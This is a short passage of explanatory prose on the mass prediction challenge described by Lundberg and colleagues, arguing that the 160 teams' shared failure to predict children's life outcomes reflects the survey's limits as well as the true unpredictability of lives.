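The evidence is weaker for life outcomes. All 160 teams worked from the same survey answers, so their shared failure is as much evidence of the survey's limits as of the unpredictability of the children's lives. The error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible is irreducible only for a given set of records, and some of it would have become predictable if the survey had asked about helpful neighbours. But no survey at age nine could have recorded later causes, such as a parent's death in an accident when the child was twelve.
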